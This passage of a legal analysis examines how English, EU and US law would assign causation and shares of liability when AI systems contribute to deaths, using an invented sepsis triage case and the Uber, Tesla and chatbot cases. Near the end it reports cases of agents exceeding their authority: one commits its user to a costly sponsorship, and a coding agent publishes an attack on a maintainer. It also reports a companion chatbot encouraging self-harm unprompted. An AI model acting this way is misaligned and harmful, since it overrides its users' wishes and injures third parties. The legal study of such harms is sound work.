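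The first step is much easier in a claim against the hospital than in one against the tool's developer. A court can compare what happened with what a competent nurse would have done, so the family may not need to explain why the software failed. To win a claim against the developer for careless testing, the family has to show that better testing would have changed the ranking.

### Reconstructing the tool's decision

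Under the Access to Health Records Act 1990, people who may have a claim over a patient's death can ask for the patient's records. These should show the mother's symptoms, her ranking and how long she waited. They may not show which version of the tool the hospital was using, what instructions the developer had given it, or how it ranked similar patients. The developer probably holds that information.

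An English court can order a likely defendant to hand over documents before a claim begins, and once it has begun the developer normally has to disclose relevant documents even if they harm its case. But the family has to know enough to ask for the right ones. *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' response to the taskforce's draft, gives the example of a fridge that overheats and catches fire after a software update. The owner has the fridge but probably cannot access its software, especially before starting a claim.

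The association also warned that uncertainty about causation would make it hard for families to find a lawyer, because a firm that took such a case would run a very large risk. This problem is worst for small claims. The parents of the 16-year-old schoolboy could recover £20,120, and a single expert report on an AI model might cost more than that.

The developer may have updated the tool several times before an expert examines it. A fair test requires the version used that evening, its instructions and settings at the time, and the exact text the nurse typed. If the developer has kept these, the expert can rerun the case. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects experts to fill gaps in the evidence in this way. According to A&O Shearman, experts might also compare the results with those produced using different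 inputs or safeguards.

If records are missing, the court may view the family's evidence more favourably. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a claim about a seaman's deafness, the employer had never measured the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's own breach of duty makes something hard to prove, judges should treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere writes that the taskforce would apply this principle to an application developer that should have recorded its system's inputs but did not.

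The rule in *Keefe* is less useful if the developer had no duty to keep the record. The EU's AI Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, so they must log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. An English family has three years to sue, so its lawyers should write immediately to the hospital and the developer, asking them to preserve the logs and the model.

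Many AI systems also give different answers to the same question, which makes error rates misleading. Suppose the tool underrates 10 in every 100 patients with sepsis, and a properly tested version would have underrated 6. If the errors are random and could affect any patient on any occasion, the better version would have had a 94 per cent chance of ranking the mother correctly, and the family would prove its first step. If the tool instead fails every time on certain kinds of patient, better testing might have fixed four of those ten failures. The chance that she was one of the four would then be only 40 per cent, and the family would lose.

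An expert could tell which explanation was right by running her details through both versions many times. The properly tested version may never have existed, in which case a later update might be the best available substitute.

According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce concluded that the problems of proof with AI are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. That seems right for the claim against the hospital, which resembles many other claims about delayed treatment, but optimistic for the claim against the developer, because the family may need the developer's software to find out what went wrong.

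### The Uber crash and the chatbot cases

US federal investigators have reconstructed one death involving an AI system in great detail. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, took twenty months to reach its conclusions.

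The recorded data showed that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its classification of her kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it restarted its prediction of her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. The company had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's own braking system while the computer was driving. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone.

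The investigators could also test what would have happened with different systems. Volvo simulated twenty variations of the crash with its braking system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in seventeen and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber ran the original sensor data through revised software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

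The Board concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety procedures had contributed. A family cannot use the Board's report in an American damages claim, but it can use the investigators' factual findings. In any case, Herzberg's husband and daughter had settled with Uber within two weeks of the crash.

No comparable agency investigates deaths linked to chatbots. Adam Raine's parents learned what he had discussed with ChatGPT because they found the conversations on his phone. Other families may not have the password. Suzanne Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the full chat history of Stein-Erik Soelberg, the son who killed her. American courts can order companies to produce such evidence once a case is under way. In a copyright dispute, for example, a federal court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised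 ChatGPT conversations.

In England a coroner may get the evidence before a civil court does. At the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017, the coroner heard that about 2,100 of the 16,300 Instagram posts she had saved, liked or shared in her last six months concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. He found in 2022 that online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". This standard is lower than the but-for test, so a similar finding about a chatbot would help a family but would not prove its claim.

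Even a complete chat log would give a chatbot victim's family less evidence than the Uber investigators had. An expert can rerun the chatbot and show that a safer version would have given a different answer, but nobody can test what the victim would have done after reading it. The family has to rely on the timing of the messages, what he said about them, and psychiatrists' opinions. The evidence in the triage case falls somewhere between the two, because doctors know how often sepsis patients survive with prompt treatment.

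### When the illness might have killed her anyway

Suppose the mother's family proves that the tool was badly tested and that a better one would have had her treated by seven o'clock. The family recovers full damages if medical experts agree that treatment by then would have given her a 70 per cent chance of living, but nothing if they agree on 40 per cent.

The House of Lords confirmed this all-or-nothing approach in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor had told Malcolm Gregg that a cancerous lump under his arm was harmless, and the delay in treatment cut his chance of surviving for ten years from 42 to 25 per cent. The Lords rejected his claim by three to two because he probably would not have survived that long even with a correct diagnosis.

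This can produce strange results if a tool makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose it delays treatment for 100 patients who all die, and nobody can tell which of them prompt treatment would have saved. If prompt treatment would have saved 40 of them, the developer compensates no one, but if it would have saved 60, the developer compensates all 100 families.

English courts allow two main exceptions to the but-for test. One applies when the defendant's wrong made a **material contribution** to the harm, meaning more than a negligible one. In *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008), poor care after a gallstone procedure left a woman weak. She also developed pancreatitis, which was nobody's fault and weakened her further. She choked on her vomit because she was too weak to clear it, and suffered brain damage. No one could say whether proper care would have prevented this, but the Court of Appeal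 held that the hospital's contribution to her weakness was enough.

The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some overseas territories, reached a similar result in *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), on facts close to the invented case. A hospital was too slow to scan and operate on a man with appendicitis, and sepsis damaged his heart and lungs. The judges held that the delay had materially contributed to the damage because the sepsis had been getting worse the whole time.

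The mother's family could therefore argue that the five-hour wait made her sepsis worse and so contributed to her death. Under *Bailey*, this argument works if the experts cannot say whether she would have lived with prompt treatment, but not if they agree that she would probably have died anyway. The odd result is that the family is better off if the experts cannot estimate her chance of survival with prompt treatment than if they agree it was 40 per cent.

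The taskforce saw no reason why material contribution could not apply to AI. *New tech old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, which negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a harmful threshold. According to Mandagere, the principle applies only where there are several wrongdoers, which would exclude the mother's family if her infection was the only other cause. But the other causes in *Bailey* and *Williams* were also natural illnesses, so the family has good authority for applying the principle even where there is only one wrongdoer.

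The other exception applies when the defendant **materially increased the risk** of harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not determine whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held each employer liable because each had increased the risk, since otherwise all of them would have escaped liability.

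The mother's family could argue that the delay increased her risk of dying, but this would probably fail. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), doctors gave a premature baby too much oxygen and he became almost blind. The oxygen might have caused his blindness, but so might several conditions common in premature babies, and the House of Lords refused to hold the hospital liable just for adding one more risk. If it were enough that a delay raised a patient's risk of dying, the claimant in *Gregg* would have won.

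The taskforce suggested a different use for *Fairchild*. Mandagere quotes its view that the "black box" nature of AI might lead courts to treat causation differently if it were scientifically impossible to show what would otherwise have happened. The best case for this might be a tool that sent each patient's details to one of two models, each negligently tested by a different company, where for some technical reason nobody could discover which model had ranked the mother. If the model could not be identified only because a company had failed to keep a log, the approach in *Keefe* would be simpler. English courts have also largely confined *Fairchild* to diseases caused by asbestos, so a family could not safely rely on it.

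### Can a system's learned behaviour break the chain?

A developer might accept that the ranking led to the death but deny having legally caused it, because the tool had learned to rank patients that way on its own. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers objected that a court might treat such learned behaviour as a new kind of intervening act. This would break the link between the developer's programming and data decisions and the harm, and the family might have nobody to sue. The association wanted the taskforce to call for an oversight mechanism if the law developed this way, but did not say how it would work.

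The taskforce's final statement is fairly reassuring. The taskforce expected companies to be liable for most foreseeable autonomous acts, and it compared an AI system to a child. Mandagere explains that a child's acts usually do not break the chain of causation, even when they are deliberate. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), for instance, a driver left his horses unattended in a busy street and a boy threw a stone at them. They bolted and injured a policeman who tried to stop them. The driver's employer was liable because mischief by a child was just the sort of thing that might happen.

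The most obvious mistake a triage tool can make is to underestimate how sick a patient is, so the developer in the invented case could hardly call the error unforeseeable. Foreseeability would be less clear if the tool had kept learning at the hospital and had begun ranking patients lower when the department was full. The developer would blame the hospital's data, but a company that sells a tool designed to learn from its users should expect it to learn some errors, and a court could hold the company responsible for not checking for them.

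The association's objection is stronger for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A&O Shearman reports that even the taskforce thought courts might struggle to hold AI providers liable at the highest levels of autonomy without developing the law.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with some of these problems. Henderson Chambers' *Proposed defective products directive* (2022) described the original proposal as reversing the burden of proof in technically complex cases. The final text is more limited. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps them do so in several ways.

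If the mother had died in an EU country that had adopted the directive, her family would first have to present enough evidence to make its claim plausible. Her hospital record, which lists her symptoms beside a routine ranking, should be enough. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for patients with sepsis. The court would have to protect trade secrets and limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, but it could also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

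If the developer refused, the court would presume that the tool was defective. It would also presume this if the tool had obviously malfunctioned, or if it did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, which can include rules on logging.

Once the family had established a defect, the court would presume that the defect caused the death if the death was of a kind typically consistent with it. For example, death from untreated sepsis is a typical result of a triage tool ranking patients with sepsis too low.

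A wider presumption also applies to families who have received the evidence but still face excessive difficulties because of technical or scientific complexity. They need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The directive does not define "likely", and if national courts take it to mean more than 50 per cent, this presumption will add little.

The developer can rebut all these presumptions. If its experts showed that the mother had only a 40 per cent chance of surviving even with prompt treatment, it would probably win. The presumptions help the family most when nobody can say what would have happened, because the uncertainty then counts against the developer instead of them.

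They also apply only to claims for defective products, so they would not help the family prove negligence by the hospital. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but later dropped it. That proposal would have let a court presume that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's output, but the family would still have had to prove that the output caused the death.

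### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission set out to consider whether the burden of proof on claimants is "too onerous", according to Freshfields' *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project*. In October 2026 the Commission provisionally proposed two changes for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties: a presumption of defect, which the company could rebut, and a "risk-sharing mechanism".

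A presumption of defect would help the mother's family if the developer had lost the logs or the model was too complex for any expert to explain. The family would still have to show that the defect killed her and persuade the court that its difficulties were exceptional. A developer with good records could argue that they were not.

Sharing risk means that a claimant receives part of the damages when the cause is uncertain, instead of all or nothing. The House of Lords did something like this for mesothelioma in *Barker v Corus* (2006), making each employer pay in proportion to the risk it had created, but Parliament reversed the result for that disease within months. The table assumes that a court would award damages in proportion to the probability that the defect caused the death, which is only one way to share the risk. It also assumes that the family has proved everything except that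 prompt treatment would have saved the mother.

| Experts' view of her chance with prompt treatment | But-for test | Material contribution | EU presumption of causation | Proportionate damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | £677,120 | Not needed | Not needed | £473,984 |
| 40 per cent | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing | £270,848 |
| Impossible to say | Nothing | £677,120 | £677,120 | Depends on the judge's estimate |

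Proportionate damages would make the total a developer pays across many patients roughly match the deaths it caused, which the but-for test does not do. But families with strong evidence would receive less if the same rule applied to them, and courts would hear more arguments about percentages. It would therefore be sensible to limit the rule to cases where the family could not otherwise win.

### How people judge what an AI system caused

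In England a judge almost always decides a wrongful-death claim alone, but in the United States a jury may have to decide what caused the death. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how ordinary people make such judgments, with nearly 700 participants in Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which someone's bank account was hacked, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party, including the AI system, caused the loss, was to blame for it and could have foreseen it. Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

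In the first experiment, a user told an AI system to make money, and the system chose to do so by hacking accounts. The 50 participants gave the system an average rating of 80 for causing the loss and the user 42. In the second experiment, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the user 82 and the system 62. Participants rated the system about the same whether it had chosen both the goal and the method or only the method.

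The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI system told a person to make money and the person decided to hack accounts. Participants gave the person over 90 and the system less than 30, so they seem to hold people more responsible than machines for the same decision.

The fourth experiment matters most for developers. In it, the developer had either skipped the system's security tests or ignored a warning from them. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions. When the system had chosen to hack the accounts, they rated the developer's causal role about as high as the system's. Adding the developer to the story reduced the user's rating but hardly affected the system's.

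In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the system had chosen the method, participants rated the tool 78, the model 69 and the user 25, about half the user's rating when the system was described as a single unit. The model's rating, lower than the tool's, might reassure foundation-model developers, since their models would often do the planning.

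These results suggest that American jurors would be willing to hold the company that built an AI system responsible for harm the system causes. They provide little evidence about whether jurors would find causation proved in the triage case. Participants knew from the stories exactly what each party had done, while the mother's family would struggle to find that out. Nobody in the stories was already ill, the harm was a theft and not a death, and participants did not hear from lawyers, discuss the case with one another or award any money.

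Participants' answers about what would otherwise have happened should concern both sides. In the first experiment, the system hacked the accounts only after the user asked it to make money, yet participants on average put the chance that the loss would have happened without the user at 38 out of 100. Some may have assumed that another user would have asked for the same thing. A judge explaining the but-for test to a jury would have to make clear that it concerns this patient on this evening, not what the tool might have done to somebody else.

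## Who pays when several companies had a part in the death?

Suppose the family in the sepsis example proves causation and the judge finds three organisations at fault. The application developer barely tested its triage tool. The foundation-model developer knew that its model underrated infections and told nobody. The hospital ignored complaints from its own nurses. The judge puts their shares of responsibility at 50, 30 and 20 per cent and values the family's loss at £1 million. The application developer, a small start-up, is insolvent and uninsured, so either the family goes without its £500,000 share or the other two defendants pay it.

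### Full recovery from one defendant in England

In England the other two defendants bear the loss. When several wrongdoers cause the same indivisible harm, such as a death, each is liable for the whole of the damages. Under this rule of joint and several liability, the family could sue only the hospital and collect £1 million from it. The family would not have to prove the percentages, or even know that the foundation-model developer existed.

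The hospital could then use the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets anyone liable for damage claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. The Act expressly covers liability to a dead person's dependants. The judge sets a "just and equitable" contribution, considering how much each party's conduct contributed to the harm and how blameworthy it was. If one party cannot pay, the judge would probably divide its share between the others in proportion to their own. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a Californian example from 1983, in which shares of 10 and 40 per cent became 20 and 80. On that approach, the model developer would end up paying £600,000 and the hospital £400,000.

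Under *Merryweather v Nixan* (1799), a wrongdoer who had paid the victim in full generally could not make another wrongdoer contribute. Parliament changed this rule in 1935.

The modern Act also lets the hospital settle with the family early, without admitting fault, and then claim against the model developer. It normally has two years to start that claim. This helps families with problems of proof as well as insolvency, because a hospital has the tool's records and its own lawyers, and may have a contractual right to information from the supplier.

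The rule can make a party with 20 per cent of the blame pay everything, and defendants object to this. The hospital's 20 per cent only compares its fault with that of the other wrongdoers. If the patient would have lived had the hospital listened to its nurses, the hospital's fault caused her death. Someone has to bear the start-up's share, and the family is the only party in the case that did nothing wrong.

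A victim's settlement with one company can still prevent the family from recovering the rest of its loss from another. In *Jameson v Central Electricity Generating Board* (1999), a man dying of an asbestos disease accepted £80,000 from his former employer for a claim worth about £130,000. After his death, his widow sued the owner of the power stations where he had worked. The House of Lords held that he had settled in full satisfaction of his claim. He therefore had no claim left against anyone else, and his widow's claim failed under the derivative condition. In *Heaton v AXA* (2002), the Lords explained that the result depends on the terms of the settlement. A patient who settles with a hospital should therefore state in writing that the sum covers only part of the loss and that the claim against the developer continues.

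### Florida and California

Florida abolished joint and several liability for most negligence and product claims in 2006. Each defendant now pays only its own percentage, so the family would receive £300,000 from the model developer, £200,000 from the hospital and nothing for the rest. If a defendant proves that someone outside the case was also at fault, the jury can assign that party a share, so each defendant has a reason to blame a company that was not sued.

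California has treated economic and non-economic losses differently since voters approved Proposition 51 in 1986. Defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as lost support and funeral costs, but each pays for non-economic losses, such as the loss of a parent's love and guidance, only in proportion to its share of the fault. The table is based on a family with £600,000 in economic losses and £400,000 in non-economic losses.

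| Rule | Model developer finally pays | Hospital finally pays | Family receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | £600,000 | £400,000 | £1,000,000 |
| California | £480,000 | £320,000 | £800,000 |
| Florida | £300,000 | £200,000 | £500,000 |

The Californian result depends heavily on who died. If the same £1 million were for the death of a teenager with no income, nearly all of it would be for non-economic loss, and the parents would receive little more than they would in Florida. This matters because most of the Californian chatbot cases involve young people.

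Product liability may let Californian families avoid this problem. In *Wimberly v Derby Cycle Corporation* (1997), a cyclist was hurt when part of his bicycle failed, and the Court of Appeal refused to divide his non-economic damages between the companies that had made and sold it. If a court treated the triage tool as a defective product, the family could probably recover its full damages from the model developer, including the start-up's share.

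Other states use a threshold. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the full damages only if it has more than half of the fault. Neither solvent defendant in the example has that much, so the family would again receive £500,000.

### Benavides v Tesla

Florida's rule has already determined how much one family can collect from a company over a death involving a partly automated car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and kept his foot on the accelerator while he felt around for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured.

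McGee settled with both families. Tesla went to trial after reportedly turning down a $60 million settlement (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025).

The jury valued the two families' losses at $129 million. Tesla's motion for a new trial (2025) lists $70 million for Angulo and $35 million for Benavides Leon's mother, which leaves $24 million for her father. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) confirms that the parents' $59 million was for their own pain and suffering.

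| | Jury's valuation | Tesla's 33 per cent | McGee's 67 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of Benavides Leon | $59m | $19.47m | $39.53m |
| Angulo | $70m | $23.10m | $46.90m |
| Total | $129m | $42.57m | $86.43m |

The amounts in Tesla's column match the award that CarComplaints reports in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla's motion gives its share as $42.3 million, but 33 per cent of $129 million is $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages for the two families to divide. Tesla must pay all of that too, so it owes $242.57 million if the judgment stands.

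The parents cannot collect McGee's $39.53 million share from Tesla. For that share, they have only what he paid in the settlement, and few drivers have insurance for anything near the full amount. For each additional percentage point of fault that Tesla's lawyers shifted to McGee, the company would have owed the parents $590,000 less. Under joint and several liability, the shift would not have reduced what Tesla owed the parents, but it would have increased what Tesla could claim from McGee. English law would have made Tesla liable for McGee's share too, but the parents' total damages would probably have been little more than the cost of a funeral, as they were for the parents of the single woman of 25.

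Tesla argues that McGee was the only cause of the crash, because he was pressing the accelerator and no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. The families' experts said that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, monitored the driver with a camera, and designed the car to brake for obstacles outside its lane. One of them, the robotics professor Mary Cummings, said in a podcast interview that the car's vision system had detected the parked Chevrolet and never alerted the driver. Tesla attached the transcript to its own motion. Tesla's point about other cars is strongest on automatic braking, but it does not answer the other two complaints, because switching Autopilot off on unsuitable roads would not have required the car to detect the Chevrolet.

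Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, with support from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and several trade associations. The associations' *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that manufacturers will leave out new safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for not adding more. It adds that a car designed to brake for objects beside the road may brake for dangers that are not there and cause a different crash.

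Punitive damages are the largest sum at stake. Florida usually limits them to three times the compensation. Tesla says the limit should be based on the $42.57 million in compensation it owes, not the jury's full $129 million. That would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million and reduce Tesla's total bill to $170.28 million. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict entirely, or at least to apply this lower limit. Tesla also argues that the Constitution allows no more in punitive damages than in compensation, which would reduce the total to $85.14 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling appears to have followed.

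### Where mock jurors put the AI system's share

In the online experiments on hacked bank accounts, participants readily blamed the AI system itself, but a real verdict form has no line for the system. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment on whom jurors blame when they can't blame the system.

The researchers recruited 199 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific, all with at least a bachelor's degree. After some training in what counts as legal fault, each participant judged two of four invented cases, for 398 records in total. In one case, a scammer used a fan's AI-generated recording, or one like it, to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with a kidney condition followed a diet from a chatbot and a friend's advice to fast. The other two concerned an AI system that reproduced an author's unpublished novel and one that deleted a shopkeeper's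 data. The victim lost $100,000 in every case, and none of the cases involved a death.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system could not legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how their percentages would affect the damages and repeated the task with a calculator that showed what each party would pay.

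About 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case, and they assigned it some fault in 97 of the 389 usable records. When they could no longer choose the system, they shifted at least some of its share to someone other than the company in 71 of those 97 records: to the user in 31, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17.

One participant assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. Once the participant could no longer blame the system, the company's share fell to 30 per cent, while the victim's rose to 25 and the user's to 45. On a $10 million loss in Florida, the company would owe $3 million, instead of the $5.5 million it would owe if it had taken over the system's share.

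The figure of 71 probably overstates the problem. It rests on the assumption that the company should take all of the system's blame, but 25 of the 97 records came from the kidnapping and diet cases, which the researchers wrote so that the company played no part in causing the harm. It also includes participants who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. On a stricter measure that allows for scaling, fault moved from the company's side to the victim or user in 26 of 95 records, or about 7 per cent of all the usable records. The effect would be small in a jury room, where other jurors can object, but large for a family whose jury shared the mistake.

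The researchers also tested whether participants would adjust their percentages of fault to get round a legal threshold. They told some participants that a victim would get nothing if he was at fault at all, or if he had half the fault. They told others that a company could owe the whole sum if it had any fault, or if it had at least 51 per cent. They expected participants to adjust the percentages to help the victim.

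Only 10 of 258 records crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned rules without a threshold. Nine of those 10 changes helped the victim. No single rule had a statistically clear effect, but together the rules raised the proportion of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

Those who did cross the threshold rarely mentioned the money. One raised the company's share from 10 to exactly 51 per cent after assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though nothing in the case suggested this. Another cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent and gave the same explanation as before.

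Nguyen and colleagues conclude that American states could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. They note that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The proposal is sensible, but the experiment supports it only in part. Participants saw their previous answers before giving new ones, which probably discouraged them from changing their minds. The cases also involved a lost book deal or a medical bill, and jurors who have heard a grieving parent testify may be more willing to find the extra percentage point of fault.

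Joint and several liability would also not protect families when a jury assigns fault to the person who died. Since 2023, Florida has barred most claimants who are more than half at fault, and the dead person's fault counts against the family. If a jury found an adult who died by suicide 50 per cent at fault, his family would recover half the damages, but at 51 per cent they would recover nothing.

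### Dividing fault by type of interaction

Juries would find it easier to set percentages if they had a principle for doing so. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes one based on how the person and the AI system were working together when the harm occurred. Yao distinguishes three types of interaction, one of which has two forms, and borrows a rule for each from existing American law.

| What was happening | Rule borrowed | Who would usually be liable |
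|---|---|---|
| The person controlled the AI step by step, as a tool | Product liability | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Joint planning: the person set a goal and the AI chose the method | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the method |
| Joint planning: the AI gave advice and the person acted on it | Professional negligence and misleading advice | The developer if it hid the system's uncertainty, the person if they ignored clear warnings |
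| The AI drifted away from anything the person had asked for | An employee's "frolic" outside the job, and strict product liability | The developer |

A court would read the log to classify the harmful step. It would ask whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of steps led from that goal to the harm, whether the system had permission for the step, and whether the system had done something risky without checking first.

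Yao applies this to four cases. An agent told to get its user a speaking slot at Davos agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The user had wanted to attend but had not chosen that method, so the developer or deployer could be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without asking. Lawyers who filed a brief full of cases invented by ChatGPT would bear most of the fault if the product had warned them to check, and less if it had presented the cases as real. A companion chatbot that begins encouraging self-harm unprompted has drifted, so the developer pays. In the fourth case, a coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Responsibility there differs from step to step, because the operator had told the agent to write a blog but had not told it to attack anyone.

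Bowen Wan's death fits the advice category fairly well, since she allegedly followed ChatGPT's plan for giving up her medication. Yao's approach would have the court examine what ChatGPT told her about its own uncertainty, which the logs could show. But the approach bases its standard for people who receive advice on lawyers and doctors, who are trained to question an adviser. Wan was a patient, and raising concerns with ChatGPT, as she did 158 times, may have been the only way she knew to check its advice.

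The approach works less well for Adam Raine. Under Yao's test, a developer is strictly liable if its chatbot raises self-harm without prompting. If the log showed that Adam had asked about it first, the harmful answers would be harder to call drift because they followed from his request. The test puts too much weight on who raised the subject. A court should care at least as much that he was 16 and that OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged his messages.

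The comparison with a frolic is also weaker than it looks. An employee on a frolic pays for the harm personally, and the employer is not liable. An AI system cannot pay, so Yao has to use strict product liability to hold the developer liable. The comparison adds little if a court already accepts that the system is a defective product.

The larger difficulty is that Yao's framework divides fault between the human and the AI side, while a family often needs to divide it among the companies on the AI side. In the triage case, the framework could help a judge compare the nurse with the tool, but not decide whether the application developer should bear 50 per cent and the company that trained the model 30 per cent. It also could not have produced the 67/33 split in *Benavides*, though a court applying it would have considered how much control McGee had over the car. Yao acknowledges that the framework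 rests mainly on American law, that nobody has tested it against the results of real cases, and that it does not help when the liable party has no money. Its most useful part may be the rule that a company which controls the log should be at a disadvantage if the log is missing.

### Companies that are hard to reach

A percentage share of liability helps the family only if they can find the company, sue it and make it pay. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce had treated a house fire caused by a fridge as a simple case, because the claimant need only show that the fridge was defective, whether the fault was in its AI system or an ordinary electrical part. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers replied that the manufacturer would blame the maker of the AI chip, which would probably be abroad. It added that the importer might be uninsured or impossible to identify, and that the manufacturer might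 even blame the owner's extension cord.

The taskforce has the stronger argument if the fault was there from the start. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the maker of a finished product is liable for a defective component inside it, and anyone else liable under the Act is jointly and severally liable with it. The manufacturer could claim a contribution from the chip maker but could not require the family to sue the chip maker instead. The lawyers' worry is more serious if a later software update introduced the fault, because a producer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. They also ask whether a consumer who downloads an update from abroad becomes its importer. That seems unlikely, since the Act covers only people who import a product in the course of business to supply it to someone else, but it would mean that the update may have no importer.

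To sue a **foreign developer** in England, the family usually needs the court's permission to serve the claim abroad. It must show that it has a real case, that the claim has a sufficient connection with England, and that England is the right place to hear it. Lady Brownlie's husband died in a car crash in Egypt in 2010, on an excursion she had booked through a hotel. She sued the hotel group's Canadian holding company, but in 2017 the Supreme Court held that it was the wrong defendant because it neither owned nor ran the hotel. In *FS Cairo v Brownlie* (2021), eleven years after the crash, the court allowed her claim against the Egyptian company to go ahead in England.

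A family whose son died in Leeds would find the connection with England easier to show, but could still sue the wrong company, because the firm that signs contracts with British users may not be the one that trained the model. If the right company has no assets in Britain, the family must also persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

**Publishers of open-weight models** release the trained model for anyone to download and run. The publisher may never know who is using it, keeps no log of the conversations, and cannot withdraw the copies. Its best defence is that someone else chose how to use the model and may have removed the safeguards. The family will usually do better suing the company that built a product on the model, if that company has any money. The 1987 Act also exempts people who supply a product outside business and without seeking profit. That exemption would protect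 a hobbyist even if the Act covered software, but not a company that gave its model away to attract paying customers.

**Firms that fine-tune a model**, by training it further for a particular job, can owe a duty of care for what they change. The original developer and the fine-tuner will each blame the other for the fault, and an expert can sometimes settle this by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. The original developer's defence is weaker if the damage was predictable. Developers have had notice of one danger since at least 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards.

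Online marketplaces often escape liability because they neither make the product nor own it. In England a supplier becomes strictly liable if it fails to identify the producer, importer or its own supplier when the injured person asks, but a marketplace can argue that it only introduced buyer and seller. In California, however, the Court of Appeal held in *Bolger v Amazon* (2020) that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company had sold through Amazon's site, because Amazon had stored it, taken the payment and shipped it. An app store also takes payments, and it approves the apps, but a court would first have to accept that an app is a product.

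**Indemnities** affect a family less directly. A model developer's contract may require an application developer to reimburse it for any claim. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), an excavator driver carelessly killed a man, and the victim's widow recovered damages from the firm that had hired out the machine and driver. The firm's contract required its customer to cover such claims. The Court of Appeal enforced it because the ban on excluding liability for death protects victims and doesn't stop companies from agreeing which of them will pay.

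The widow received her money either way, but an indemnity is useful only if the company that gave it can pay. In the triage example, a start-up that had indemnified the model developer would be responsible for 80 per cent of the damages instead of 50, so it would be more likely to fail. If it did, the model developer would still owe the family the full damages in England. In Florida, the family would lose the start-up's own 50 per cent.

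### Whom the reforms would add

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lists more possible defendants than the 1987 Act, so a victim of a product from outside the EU should usually have someone inside the EU to sue.

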